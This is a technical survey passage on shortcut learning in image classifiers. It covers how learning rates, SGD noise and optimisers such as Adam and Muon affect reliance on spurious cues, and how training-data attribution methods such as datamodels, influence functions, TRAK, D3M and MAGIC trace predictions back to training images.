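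Cue-conflict tests would be better evidence about texture. The only relevant result so far, from the learning-rate experiment in Hermann, Chen and Kornblith's supplement, suggests the same conclusion.

### Confident mistakes

Barsbey and colleagues' explanation begins when a network has learned the shortcut but not yet the core feature, so it labels majority images correctly and minority images wrongly. Large steps make its weights and scores grow quickly, and it soon makes these mistakes with great confidence. As its confidence grows, the cross-entropy loss keeps rising on the mistakes and almost vanishes on the correct answers. The minority images therefore come to dominate the loss, as if they carried extra weight.

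Suppose that 5% of the images are in the minority, and that the shortcut gives majority images a margin of k and minority images a margin of −k. The minority's share of the loss is then

0.05 log(1 + e^k) / [0.05 log(1 + e^k) + 0.95 log(1 + e^(−k))]

The next table compares this with the minority's share of the total push on the weights, where each image's push is measured by the slope of its loss.

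| Margin k | Minority's share of the loss | Minority's share of the push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 13% |
| 2.94 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 89% |

Barsbey and colleagues prove that multiplying all the scores by k makes the ratio of minority loss to majority loss grow like k·e^(αk), where α is the majority's margin before scaling.

At a margin of 2.94, the two groups push the shortcut's weight equally hard in opposite directions. A network that takes small steps approaches this point from below and stops there, so it needs something else to reach a margin of 5. A large step can overshoot this point. For example, if full-batch gradient descent trains a single weight, starting at zero, on a shortcut of size 2, a learning rate of 3 raises the margin to 5.4 in the first step. The minority pushes it back to 4.85, 4.35 and 3.90 over the next three steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, the margin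 never exceeds 2.94.

The example also shows a limit of the explanation, because the slope of the loss with respect to the margin never exceeds 1, however confident the mistake. As the margin rises from 2.94 to 5.4, the minority's push hardly grows, and its share rises mainly because the majority's push shrinks. If the network also has an unused core feature of size 1, the total push towards that feature falls from 0.095 to 0.054. In this model, confident mistakes therefore weaken the shortcut without speeding up the learning of the core feature.

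In a network with several layers, the effect could be stronger, because the gradient for one layer is multiplied by the weights of the others. A second theorem of Barsbey and colleagues accounts for this multiplication. It divides the network into a core part and a shortcut part, and shows that the gradients on the shortcut part become far larger. But it assumes that the core part has already learned a stable rule. The theorem can therefore explain how a network discards a shortcut, but not how it learns the rule that replaces it.

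The researchers give some evidence for that assumption. In a ResNet-18 trained on Coloured MNIST at a learning rate of 0.1, nearly all the neurons that responded mainly to digit class after about ten steps still did so at the end of training, while those that responded mainly to colour often changed.

They also recorded the largest share of a minibatch's loss that came from minority images at any point in training. Across learning rates and datasets, this share correlated very strongly with test accuracy. The explanation predicts this correlation, but a higher learning rate could raise both quantities without one causing the other. Focal loss provides something closer to a causal test, because it gives badly classified images more weight without taking larger steps. It matched high learning rates on two of the three datasets and fell 7 points short on the third, MNIST-CIFAR.

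Puli and colleagues had proposed instead that high learning rates help because unstable training keeps the margins from growing large and unequal. As evidence, they showed that the average losses of majority and minority images were closer together in networks trained at high rates. Barsbey and colleagues found the opposite on two datasets. On Double MNIST, the majority's average loss was about 0.0095 times the minority's at a low rate, but only 0.0000074 times at a high rate. On Coloured MNIST, the ratio fell only slightly, from 0.0039 at a low rate to 0.0034 at a high rate. The two accounts may describe different stages of training, since scores can grow quickly at first and then stop growing when training becomes unstable. Weight decay, which Puli and colleagues used and Barsbey and colleagues mostly did not, also holds the scores down.

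### Separating the explanations

The theories of why large learning rates or small batches help make different predictions about two simple changes to an experiment.

| Explanation | Can it work with full batches? | Can it work if the shortcut is never wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning order (Li, Wei and Ma) | Yes, with another source of noise | Yes |
| Oscillating predictions (Lu and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
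| Variance penalty | No | No |
| Confident mistakes | Yes | No |

A large learning rate reduced the network's reliance on Li, Wei and Ma's planted patch even though the patch never indicated the wrong class. Neither confident mistakes on minority images nor the variance penalty can explain this result, because there were no such images. At least one other mechanism must contribute when the shortcut is reliable.

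The batch-size results of Barsbey and colleagues suggest that noise plays a role, but they do not rule out confident mistakes. With a 2.5% minority, about 93% of batches of three images contain no minority image, and all of these strengthen the shortcut. Small batches can therefore also push the margin past the point of balance, until a minority image arrives and pushes it back. Noise and large steps would then both be causes of the confident mistakes.

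One test would be to train networks with full batches at several learning rates on a dataset with a minority group. If high rates still helped, the variance penalty could not be the reason. Barsbey and colleagues report no such runs. They do cite Rosenfeld and Risteski, who found that networks gave less weight to unreliable features under gradient descent and SGD, but not under gradient flow, where the steps are infinitely small. This suggests that finite steps have an effect of their own.

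### Full-batch training

That test is hard to run because full-batch training becomes unstable when the curvature of the loss exceeds 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that the largest curvature during full-batch training hovers at or just above this limit. Training does not necessarily diverge there, although it would diverge above the limit on a simple bowl-shaped loss.

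Smith, Elsen and De use the same limit to distinguish two regimes of SGD. With small batches, noise determines the best learning rate, which rises in proportion to the batch size. With large batches, the curvature of the loss determines the best rate, which no longer rises with batch size. Increasing the batch size further then reduces the noise, and no usable learning rate can restore it.

They tested whether this loss of noise matters by training a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 9,725 steps at every batch size, tuning the learning rate each time. Test accuracy was 94.9% with batches of 2,048 and 92.5% with batches of 16,384. The number of steps was fixed and the larger batches reached a lower training loss, so neither extra steps nor better fitting can explain the advantage of the smaller batches.

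Full-batch training can nevertheless match SGD if other changes replace the noise. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in every batch and reached 95.7% accuracy, about the same as a strong SGD baseline, with random augmentation in both cases. The full-batch network still reached over 95% without any randomness in training.

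Their recipe used more steps, clipped the gradient's norm and added an explicit penalty based on the one that Smith, Dherin and colleagues derived for SGD. That penalty includes the variance penalty, so the study is close to the direct test that the theory needs, but it measured only ordinary accuracy and changed several parts of the recipe at once. Clipping could also work against the mechanism of Barsbey and colleagues, because it shrinks the large updates that confident mistakes cause.

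In at least one simple model, the randomness itself changes what a network learns. *The Effect of SGD Batch Size on Autoencoder Learning* (Ghosh, Frei and colleagues, 2025) studies a single-neuron network that learns to reproduce its inputs, which are all orthogonal to one another. With full batches, training ends near the direction of the random starting weights and spreads the weight over many inputs. With a smaller batch of any size, even one that leaves out a single example, training ends at a solution that concentrates on few inputs and is nearly orthogonal to the starting direction. Both solutions minimise the loss.

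### Sparse features

A similar preference for few features may explain part of the benefit of large steps in ordinary networks. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* reports that the final test error of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ranged from 12% to 35%, depending on the learning rate and when it dropped. At large rates, the training loss soon leveled off, but the longer this phase lasted, the better the network did once the rate dropped.

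The proposed reason is that SGD noise grows with the loss. The paper shows that, with squared error, an SGD step on one image is the same as a full-batch step with the labels changed by random errors whose variance is proportional to the loss. A small learning rate quickly reduces the loss and the noise with it, while a large one keeps both from falling toward zero because the weights bounce between the sides of a valley of the loss surface.

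This noise can remove features the network does not need. In a simple model, each feature's weight is the product of two numbers, u and v, and the noise on each number is proportional to the other. If u and v are equal, each noisy step multiplies both by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. Its average is 1, but one step of each kind multiplies u by 0.75, so a typical value shrinks towards zero. The gradient restores the weights needed to fit the data, and the others disappear. The paper's extension of this result to deep networks is a conjecture supported by experiments.

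Sparsity helps against a shortcut only if the training set includes minority images, for which the shortcut predicts the wrong label. A classifier that relies on the shortcut must also memorise these images, which takes many additional features, so using the core feature alone is sparser. Without such images, the shortcut is as sparse as the core feature, and a preference for sparsity favours neither.

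### Fresh data, starting weights and training-set size

The benefits of noise seem to depend on training repeatedly on the same images. Vyas and colleagues propose that when every image is new, SGD follows nearly the same path as noiseless gradient descent, and noise only slows it down. They tested this by training with a small batch and then switching to a large one. The loss quickly dropped to that of a network trained with large batches throughout, then followed the same curve. If the noise had led to a different kind of solution, the two losses should not have matched after the switch.

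Their experiments with fresh data used CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images, and a large collection of web text. The ImageNet experiment only approximated fresh data, using ten epochs of augmented images. They also prove that noise does not change the average path for a quadratic loss, but the proof assumes that the noise has constant strength. It therefore does not apply to the variance penalty, which exists because the noise is stronger at some weights than at others.

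Fresh data also removes one of the main difficulties with shortcuts, because a network that never sees a minority image twice gains nothing by memorising it. The network can lower its loss on later minority images only by using a better cue, so noise may have less to correct. Vyas and colleagues did not measure shortcuts or the separate effect of larger steps, so a high learning rate could still matter in a single pass through the data.

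With repeated data, noise can help in some training regimes and do harm in others. Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023) found this in *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning* by varying both the amount of noise and the scale of the starting weights on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks that start at a large scale are "lazy", meaning they fit the data while barely changing their features, whereas those that start at a small scale learn new features. More noise and a smaller starting scale both move a network out of the lazy regime, but they can have opposite effects on accuracy.

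The level at which SGD noise begins to affect the trained network follows a power law in the number of training images, so a learning rate and batch size that have a noticeable effect on one dataset may have none on a dataset of a different size. This is a good reason to be cautious with small benchmarks such as Waterbirds, which has fewer than 5,000 training images.

Sclocchi and colleagues also find that a key effect of noise comes late, when the network is fitting the last of the data. Noise then forces the network to develop larger informative weights, which takes longer. This seems to conflict with the early effect Barsbey and colleagues observed, and with Smith, Elsen and De's finding that noise helps mainly early in training. The studies used different networks and schedules, and none measured when noise affects reliance on a shortcut. If noise makes weights larger, it could also make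 the network more confident in its mistakes, but nobody has tested this.

### Adam

Much of the theory assumes plain SGD, but many networks are now trained with other optimisers, such as Adam. Adam divides the running average of each weight's gradient by a measure of that gradient's recent size. Weights with small gradients therefore move almost as fast as weights with large gradients, which might help a network learn a weak core feature alongside a strong shortcut.

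Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared gradient descent with Adam on artificial data in which one coordinate nearly separates the classes and a second adds some information. Full-batch gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 learned a straight boundary that used only the first coordinate, while Adam learned a bent one that used both. The experiment does not replace the missing full-batch test, because its data has no minority group and the first coordinate is not a shortcut. Adam's advantage in accuracy was also well under one percentage point.

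The difference was larger on domino images with a 5% minority. A ResNet-18 trained with SGD had a worst-group accuracy of 0.8%, compared with 14.2% for Adam. After the researchers retrained the last layer on balanced data, the figures were 71.0% and 84.7%, so the Adam network had learned more about the photographs. But SGD started at a learning rate of 0.001 and Adam at 0.0001, and the paper reports no tuning of either rate for this dataset. 0.001 is the lowest SGD rate that Barsbey and colleagues tried with a ResNet-18 on their version of these images. A higher SGD rate might have narrowed the gap.

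Learning rate is less likely to explain another of their results. The researchers used SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 to train a small network on handwritten digits with a coloured patch that always matched the class. When they swapped the patch colours, that network classified 66.6% of the images correctly, compared with 86% for a network trained with Adam.

On the standard image benchmarks, Adam's advantage nearly disappeared. Worst-group accuracy was 72.0% with SGD and 73.4% with Adam on Waterbirds, and 67.6% and 68.2% on CelebA. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. But Adam's advantage was large on two text datasets with known shortcuts. On MultiNLI, where the task is to classify how two sentences relate, worst-group accuracy was 54.4% with SGD and 67.2% with Adam. On CivilComments, where the task is to classify whether an online comment is toxic, it was 43.7%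 with SGD and 69.6% with Adam. All four comparisons used pretrained networks, so pretraining alone does not explain the small differences on images.

Theory does not consistently favour Adam either. Vasudeva and colleagues cite a proof that, in a linear model that can fit all the data, Adam approaches the solution whose largest single weight is as small as possible. Gradient descent instead minimises the sum of squared weights. The table applies both biases to the earlier linear example, with 20 minority images and a shortcut of size 10. It assumes that each image has 300 noise values of +1 or −1 and compares two solutions that give every image a margin of at least 1. In each row, the bias favours the solution with the lower value.

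| Quantity kept small | Core feature only | Shortcut and memorised exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights (gradient descent) | 1 | 0.28 |
| Largest single weight (Adam) | 1 | 0.10 |
| Sum of absolute weights (a bias towards sparse solutions) | 1 | about 7 |

Adam's bias favours the shortcut even more strongly than gradient descent's does, because memorisation spreads many small weights over the noise. A bias towards sparse solutions favours the core feature. In this model, Adam should therefore do worse than gradient descent, contrary to the experiments. A likely reason is that real networks do not train long enough to reach these limiting solutions, so how fast they learn each cue matters more.

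The learning rate also matters under different optimisers. Barsbey and colleagues found the same benefit from high rates with Adam. With PSGD, an optimiser that rescales the gradient using estimates of curvature, a ResNet-50's accuracy on Coloured MNIST ranged from 24% to 93% across learning rates.

### Muon and the opposite effect of noise

Muon treats a layer's gradient as a matrix, splits it into independent directions and gives them all the same strength, whereas SGD moves fastest in the strongest directions. *To Use or not to Use Muon* reports that, on digits with a full-strength pixel encoding the label, the final SGD network relied more on the digit and the final Muon network more on the pixel. The paper's comparison across pixel strengths uses the best accuracy each network reached during training on digits without the pixel. This favours an optimiser that finds a good solution at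 any point in training, even if it doesn't keep it, and a practitioner could identify that point only with images that lack the shortcut.

According to *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026), SGD noise makes Muon behave more like gradient descent. In their linear model, full-batch Muon responds only to the sign of the remaining error in each direction, so errors of 2 and 1 produce equally fast learning. If random noise with a standard deviation of 5 is added before taking the sign, it often reverses the sign, and more often for the smaller error. The average response is then 0.31 for the error of 2 and 0.16 for the error of 1, almost exactly in proportion to the errors, so the network learns strong features before weak ones, as it does under gradient descent.

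Noise here strengthens simplicity bias, whereas in some theories it helps a network give up a shortcut. Vasudeva and colleagues similarly found that Adam learned a boundary closer to a straight line with batches of 50 than with full batches. Jacobs and Burkholz also report that smaller batches led to simpler internal representations in vision and language models. They did not test shortcuts, but their theory implies that reducing the batch size under Muon could increase reliance on a strong shortcut and reduce reliance on a weak one.

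Muon may have other advantages. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, found that networks trained with Muon were more robust to corrupted images and had larger margins than those trained with Adam or SGD. These findings don't show whether Muon reduces reliance on shortcuts, because networks can resist blur and noise while still relying on a misleading background, and in Puli and colleagues' linear model, the pursuit of large margins is itself a cause of shortcut learning.

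## Tracing predictions to training images with datamodels

A classifier that recognises cows by the grass must have learned this from training images of cows on grass. Retraining it without those images should change its predictions, and the size of the change measures how much the predictions depended on them. Data attribution estimates such effects for every training image. Leaving images out one at a time would take 50,000 training runs on CIFAR-10, and a single image usually has too small an effect to detect. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) instead leave out a different half of the images in each run and use regression to separate their effects.

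### Fitting a datamodel

A datamodel is a simple function that predicts a network's output on one test image from the list of images in its training set. It ignores what the training images look like and uses only whether each one is present. Ilyas and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Draw a random subset of the training images, for example half of them.
2. Train a network from scratch on this subset.
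3. Record the network's margin on the test image, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score.
4. Repeat this many times, then fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which images were in the subset.

Let xₖⱼ be 1 if run k included training image j and 0 if it did not, and let fₖ be the margin in that run. With m runs, the fit chooses a constant θ₀ and one weight θⱼ per training image to minimise

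(1/m) · Σₖ (θ₀ + Σⱼ θⱼxₖⱼ − fₖ)² + λ · Σⱼ |θⱼ|

A positive weight means that the training image helps the network classify the test image, and a negative weight means that it hurts. The last term, the lasso penalty, sets small weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that each prediction depends on relatively few training images. A fit to 300,000 runs without the penalty predicted new runs worse than a fit to 10,000 runs with the penalty at the best λ.

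For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks (ResNet-9), each on a random half of the training set. Training one network took 17 seconds on one graphics processor. A machine with eight of these processors could train 40,000 networks a day, or all 300,000 in about a week. Each network yields a margin for every one of the 10,000 test images, so the training runs don't have to be repeated for each image.

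### A small example

Suppose that a researcher varies only three training images and always keeps the rest. The three images show a cow on sand, a cow on grass and a camel on sand, and the test image is another cow on sand. One run on each of the eight combinations gives these margins:

| Images included | Margin |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.6 |
| Cow on sand | 2.4 |
| Cow on grass | 1.1 |
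| Camel on sand | −1.2 |
| Both cows | 3.1 |
| Cow on sand, camel on sand | 1.0 |
| Cow on grass, camel on sand | −0.4 |
| All three | 1.4 |

Because every combination occurs once, the unpenalised weight of an image is the average margin with it minus the average margin without it. For the cow on sand, this is 1.975 − 0.025 = 1.95. The weight is 0.6 for the cow on grass and −1.6 for the camel. The constant is 0.525. With λ = 0.3, the lasso penalty moves every weight 0.6 closer to zero, so the weights become 1.35, 0 and −1.0.

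The unpenalised datamodel predicts a margin of 1.475 with all three training images and −0.475 without the cow on sand. Removing that image should therefore make the network misclassify the test image. The network trained without it did so, with a margin of −0.4.

The camel image's negative weight does not prove that the network uses the background, since any camel image might lower the margin on a cow image. If an image of a camel on grass had a weight near zero, the sand would be the likely reason for the difference.

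### How well the fit predicts

Ilyas and colleagues compared the predictions with the average margin of 100 networks trained on the same new subset and found a correlation above 0.99. Part of this correlation arises because it pools many test images, some easier than others, but the relationship also held for individual images.

Predicting the effect of removing chosen images from the full training set is harder, because the datamodel was fitted to random halves of that set. The researchers removed between 10 and 1,280 images, selected in several ways, and retrained. Predicted and actual changes in margin correlated at 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a dataset of satellite images. These correlations are also pooled over removals of very different sizes.

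The datamodels also show how few training images some predictions depend on. For about half of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, removing about 250 specific training images, or 0.5% of the training set, was enough to make networks misclassify the test image on average. For a fifth of the test images, removing 40 was enough, while the best alternative method for choosing images had to remove more than 600 for the same share. Retraining confirmed the misclassification in over 90% of cases. Changing labels was more effective than removing images, and 35 wrong labels were enough for half of the test images.

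### Differences between runs

Two networks trained on the same subset with different seeds give different margins. A datamodel estimates the average margin over such runs, so it describes what a training procedure tends to produce rather than what any one network does.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured the size of these differences in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the variance between runs on the same subset was 3.43 times the variance from the choice of subset. About 77% of the variation in a typical test image's margin is therefore unrelated to which images the network was trained on. In two language tasks that start from pretrained networks, the ratios were only 0.19 and 0.39.

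This noise increases the number of networks needed. Suppose a researcher estimates an image's weight from N runs, half of them with the image, as a difference between two averages. If the researcher trains R networks on each subset, the variance of the estimate is about

4(Rσ_F² + σ_ε²)/N

where σ_F² is the variance between subsets and σ_ε² the variance between runs. At a ratio of 3.43 and with R = 1, the researcher needs 4.4 times as many runs as if training were deterministic. Repeating runs on the same subset only makes this worse, so it is better to draw a new subset each time.

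Because the datamodels for all test images are fitted to the same runs, their errors can be correlated. For example, a network that happens to be unusually good at dogs has high margins on many pictures of dogs. These correlated errors could make the weights of two test images look more alike than they should.

### Finding images that share a cue

A datamodel gives each CIFAR-10 test image a list of 50,000 weights, one per training image. If two test images have similar lists, the network's predictions on them depend on the same training images, possibly because the two share a cue. Two lists can also be nearly opposite. For example, if a network uses the background, training images of camels on sand would help it classify a test image of a camel on sand but hurt it on a cow on sand.

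Ilyas and colleagues looked for such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the lists vary most. Test images at the same end of a direction shared visible features, such as pose and colours. Images at opposite ends either shared the feature but belonged to different classes, or belonged to the same class but differed in the feature. Removing the training images that mattered most to a direction and retraining the networks lowered accuracy at one end and raised it at the other. This is good evidence that the networks treat these images as groups and that the pattern is not just an effect of correlated errors.

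A large datamodel weight can reflect a shared feature that is not a shortcut. A bird's pose, for example, may be just as useful under new conditions. To establish that a feature is a shortcut, someone still has to identify it and test the network on images where it is misleading. Near-duplicates can also produce large weights. For about 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images, most annotators judged that a training image came from the same scene.

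The weights refer to the same training images whatever the network, so researchers can also compare two training recipes by their datamodels.

### Influence functions

Influence functions are a much cheaper way to estimate the effect of an image, because they need only one trained network. They estimate how far the minimum of the loss would move if one image counted slightly less. If ∇f is the gradient of the output on the test image, H the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss and ∇ℓᵢ the gradient of the loss on training image i, removing that image changes the output by about

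(1/n) · ∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

A simple case is estimating the average of ten numbers by minimising the squared error. If the average is 5, the formula predicts that removing a 9 lowers it by 0.4, but the true drop is 0.44.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, which is rarely true of deep networks. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) applied the method to a convolutional network that had not converged, after adding a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian H to make it invertible.

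*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence-function estimates with the results of retraining. For a small network trained on flower measurements, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. It also fell as networks became deeper or wider. On MNIST, the Pearson correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.95 with a tiny CNN but 0.24 with a ResNet-50. On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15.

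Part of the problem is that the comparison is noisy. On ImageNet, training for two more epochs on the full training set changed the loss on one test image by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of leaving out one image in 1.2 million. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that low correlations are expected when training is very noisy. For example, if removing an image changes the average margin by 0.01 and the margin varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, it takes 80,000 runs with the image and 80,000 without it to estimate the effect with a standard error of 0.005.

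But noise cannot explain all the failures. Basu and colleagues trained the flower networks with full-batch gradient descent and retrained them from the weights already reached, so there was no SGD noise or new random start. The method still did much worse without weight decay. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) summarises another explanation from earlier work, that in practice influence calculations estimate something other than the effect of retraining without the image.

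### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, combine the low cost of gradient methods with averaging over several networks. They treat a trained network as if its output were a linear function of its weights near the values that training reached. This turns the classifier into a logistic regression, a simple model for which good attribution formulas exist, with the gradients of the network's outputs as its inputs. A random projection shortens each gradient from millions of numbers to a manageable list. The score of training image i is then

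τᵢ = φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

Here φ and φᵢ are the shortened gradients for the test image and training image i, Φ contains those of all training images, and pᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class of image i. TRAK averages each of the two parts of the formula over networks trained on different random subsets, multiplies the two averages, and sets small scores to zero.

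The factor 1 − pᵢ gives images with large margins low scores, for the same reason that they contribute little to the gradient in gradient starvation. Minority images that some networks have memorised can still have a high average factor if each network trains on half of the images, because about half of the networks have never seen a given minority image. If the factor is 0.01 in the networks that memorised the image and 0.9 in the others, the average is about 0.46.

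Park and colleagues evaluate attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score. They train networks on random subsets of the training images, add up the attribution scores of the images in each subset, and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the networks' actual outputs. By this measure, TRAK was about as accurate as datamodels while using less than a hundredth of the computation on average, and it was clearly better than influence functions.

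The evaluation takes a lot of compute and is noisy. Park and colleagues trained five networks on each of 100 subsets. According to Vary and colleagues, averaging R runs per subset multiplies a method's true correlation by 1/√(1 + v/R), where v is the ratio of the two variances. With v = 3.43, even a perfect method would score about 0.77 with five runs per subset and 0.92 with twenty. Low scores on CIFAR-10 are therefore partly due to measurement noise.

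Vary and colleagues correct for this by estimating the variance between runs from as few as two runs per subset. In their tests, this reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings. A second correction, for the small number of subsets, made 32 subsets as accurate as 96 on CIFAR-10. The tail-patch score, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2024 for language models, needs no retraining. It is the increase in the probability of the target text after one more gradient step on the highest-scoring training examples. In *LoRIF* (2026), this score agreed closely with the linear datamodeling score for all but one of the attribution methods compared.

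### Removing the images that harm a group

*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh et al., 2024) uses TRAK scores to improve worst-group accuracy. The method averages the scores over the validation images in each group, which gives every training image one score per group. It then combines these scores, weighting each group by the exponential of its loss, and removes the training images whose combined score is negative.

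Suppose one group has a loss of 0.2 and another a loss of 1.2. Their weights are then 0.27 and 0.73. A training image with a score of 1 for the first group and −0.5 for the second has a combined score of about −0.10, so the method removes it even though it helps the first group more than it hurts the second.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. CelebA-Blond is the standard hair-colour task, and CelebA-Age is the task of classifying a person as young or old. Gender is the shortcut in both.

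| | Group labels needed | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 |
| D3M | Validation images | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| D3M with automatic groups | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 |
| Retraining the last layer | Validation images | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| Equal numbers from each group | All images | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 |
| Training for the worst group | All images | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 |

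CelebA-Age has 40,000 majority and 10,000 minority images, so balancing the groups means discarding 30,000. D3M got a better result by removing about 10,000. Average accuracy across the groups also rose, from 78.0% to 81.1%.

The comparison with ordinary training probably overstates the benefit. Puli and colleagues got considerably higher figures from ordinary training by tuning it for the worst group, though their set-up was different. The comparison with balancing is more informative, because it concerns which images to remove.

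Some of the images that D3M removed were not typical examples of the shortcut. Images of young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows were among those with the lowest scores, and many of these had wrong labels, such as platinum blond people labelled as having grey hair. When Jain and colleagues removed all images in the five worst such categories, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 68.4%. Poor performance on a group can thus come partly from a few misleading images, as well as from the overall correlation between gender and age.

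The version without group labels splits the validation images in each class along the main direction in which their scores vary, and puts 35% of them into the lower-performing group. This assumes that the most prominent difference between images is also the one that causes errors. On a text dataset, the researchers had to pick the direction by inspection.

Jain and colleagues also applied the method to ImageNet, where nobody had labelled the groups in advance. The main directions corresponded to recognisable differences between images, such as whether a photo of a tench included a person. For four classes, the researchers sorted the test images into groups by hand and measured accuracy on the group where the classifier did worse.

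| Class and difference between groups | Ordinary training | D3M, groups labelled by hand | D3M, automatic groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf: coat colour | 22.6 | 52.4 | 39.3 |
| Tench: person present or absent | 78.1 | 86.9 | 80.0 |
| Cauliflower: cooked or uncooked | 63.6 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| Strawberry: on a plate or not | 35.6 | 51.9 | 50.5 |

Overall ImageNet accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points. The groups are small, but accuracy improved in all four classes. The tench result fits the earlier finding that BagNets use anglers' fingers as evidence for the fish.

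### Attribution for a single network

Datamodels and TRAK cannot fully explain why a particular network made a mistake, because they describe an average over many runs. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes the randomness by fixing the starting weights and the order of the images, so the trained network depends only on each image's weight in the loss. The method works backwards through every training step and adds up each image's effect through that step. This gives the exact derivative of the output with respect to the image's weight in the loss, without assuming that training reached a minimum.

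When the researchers removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, MAGIC's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses. The best earlier methods reached 0.25. The gap would probably be smaller for average behaviour, which those methods estimate. MAGIC became less accurate as the share of removed images rose to 20%, because a derivative approximates only small changes well. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source attribution library, obtained scores for MAGIC on a language model comparable to the published ones, checked against 400 retrainings.

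For a single CIFAR-10 test image, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation as training the network, while TRAK takes 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC. But MAGIC's computation grows in proportion to the number of test images, whereas TRAK's hardly changes. This growth matters less for studying shortcuts because MAGIC can take the derivative of any single number, so one calculation could attribute the average loss on a whole minority group.

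MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which a small change in an image's weight has a roughly proportional effect. Many standard training recipes are not smooth. One remedy is to train normally for a few hundred steps and attribute only what happens afterwards. This is a serious limitation for studying shortcuts, because a network may learn the shortcut in those first steps.

### Effects beyond the average

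A training image can also affect how much results vary between runs. Suppose that every network trained with a certain minority image classifies a test image with a margin of 2. Without that image, half of the networks learn the core feature and have a margin of 5, while the other half learn the shortcut and have a margin of −1. The average is still 2, so a datamodel would assign the image no effect, even though removing it makes half of the networks misclassify the test image.

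Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define attribution as predicting how removing an image changes the whole distribution of outputs over runs. They measure the change in mean, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is roughly how far the outputs must move to turn one into the other. In the example, the mean does not change, the variance rises from 0 to 9 and the distance is 3. In a small regression task, the training point that most affected the mean was not the one that most affected the distribution. On MNIST, they used the method to identify images whose removal reduced the variation between runs, and confirmed the reduction by retraining.

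They also give influence functions a new justification. If the learning rate falls gradually and training settles in a local minimum, the exact derivative through the training steps approaches the influence function, except in directions where the loss is flat. This holds even if the loss has more than one minimum. The result applies to long training runs, so it does not guarantee that influence functions are accurate for networks whose training stops earlier.

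Influence estimates also vary with the random seed. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TRAK and another gradient method give inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changes. It proposes a definition of influence based on hypothesis tests over many training runs. A list of the most influential images computed from a single network is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.

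### Limits of a linear fit

A linear datamodel adds up a separate effect for each training image, so it cannot represent images that are interchangeable or that work only in combination. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training images. The output is 1 if the training set includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4, and 0 otherwise. If every group is present half the time, the best linear fit gives each a weight of 3/8 and has a constant of −3/16. It predicts 9/16 both when only groups 1 and 2 are present and when only groups 1 and 3 are, but the true values are 0 and 1.

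Shortcuts often involve interchangeable images, because many pictures can teach the same cue. Suppose any one of ten images is enough to teach it. A random half of the training set lacks all ten only about once in 1,000 draws, so a datamodel fitted to such halves gives each image almost no weight. A random tenth lacks all ten 35% of the time. Consistent with this, Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels fitted to small subsets are better at detecting the effects of large groups of images, while those fitted to large subsets are better for small groups. They trained 1.5 million networks on random tenths of CIFAR-10.

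Even small subsets do not help much with a shortcut that is present throughout the dataset. In random halves of the Waterbirds training set, the minority's share typically stays within about 0.3 points of 5%, so the fit provides little information about what would happen if the minority were absent or made up half of the images. Networks trained on half of the data also have fewer exceptions to memorise, which increases reliance on the shortcut in Puli and colleagues' linear model. A datamodel may therefore exaggerate how much a network trained on all the images relies on the shortcut.

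Finally, attribution identifies which training images influence a prediction, but not which cues in those images are responsible. If a picture of a cow on sand has a large weight, the reason could be the sand, the cow's pose or the light. To find out which, researchers have to change the picture.

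## Comparing training recipes with datamodels and patch tests

*ModelDiff*, released in 2022 and published at a conference in 2023, compares training recipes using datamodels and patch tests. It finds groups of test images on which two recipes use the training data differently. For the patch test, a researcher guesses which cue the images in a group share, inserts it into other images and measures how networks from each recipe respond. One of the paper's three case studies compares high and low SGD noise.

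### From datamodels to a candidate cue

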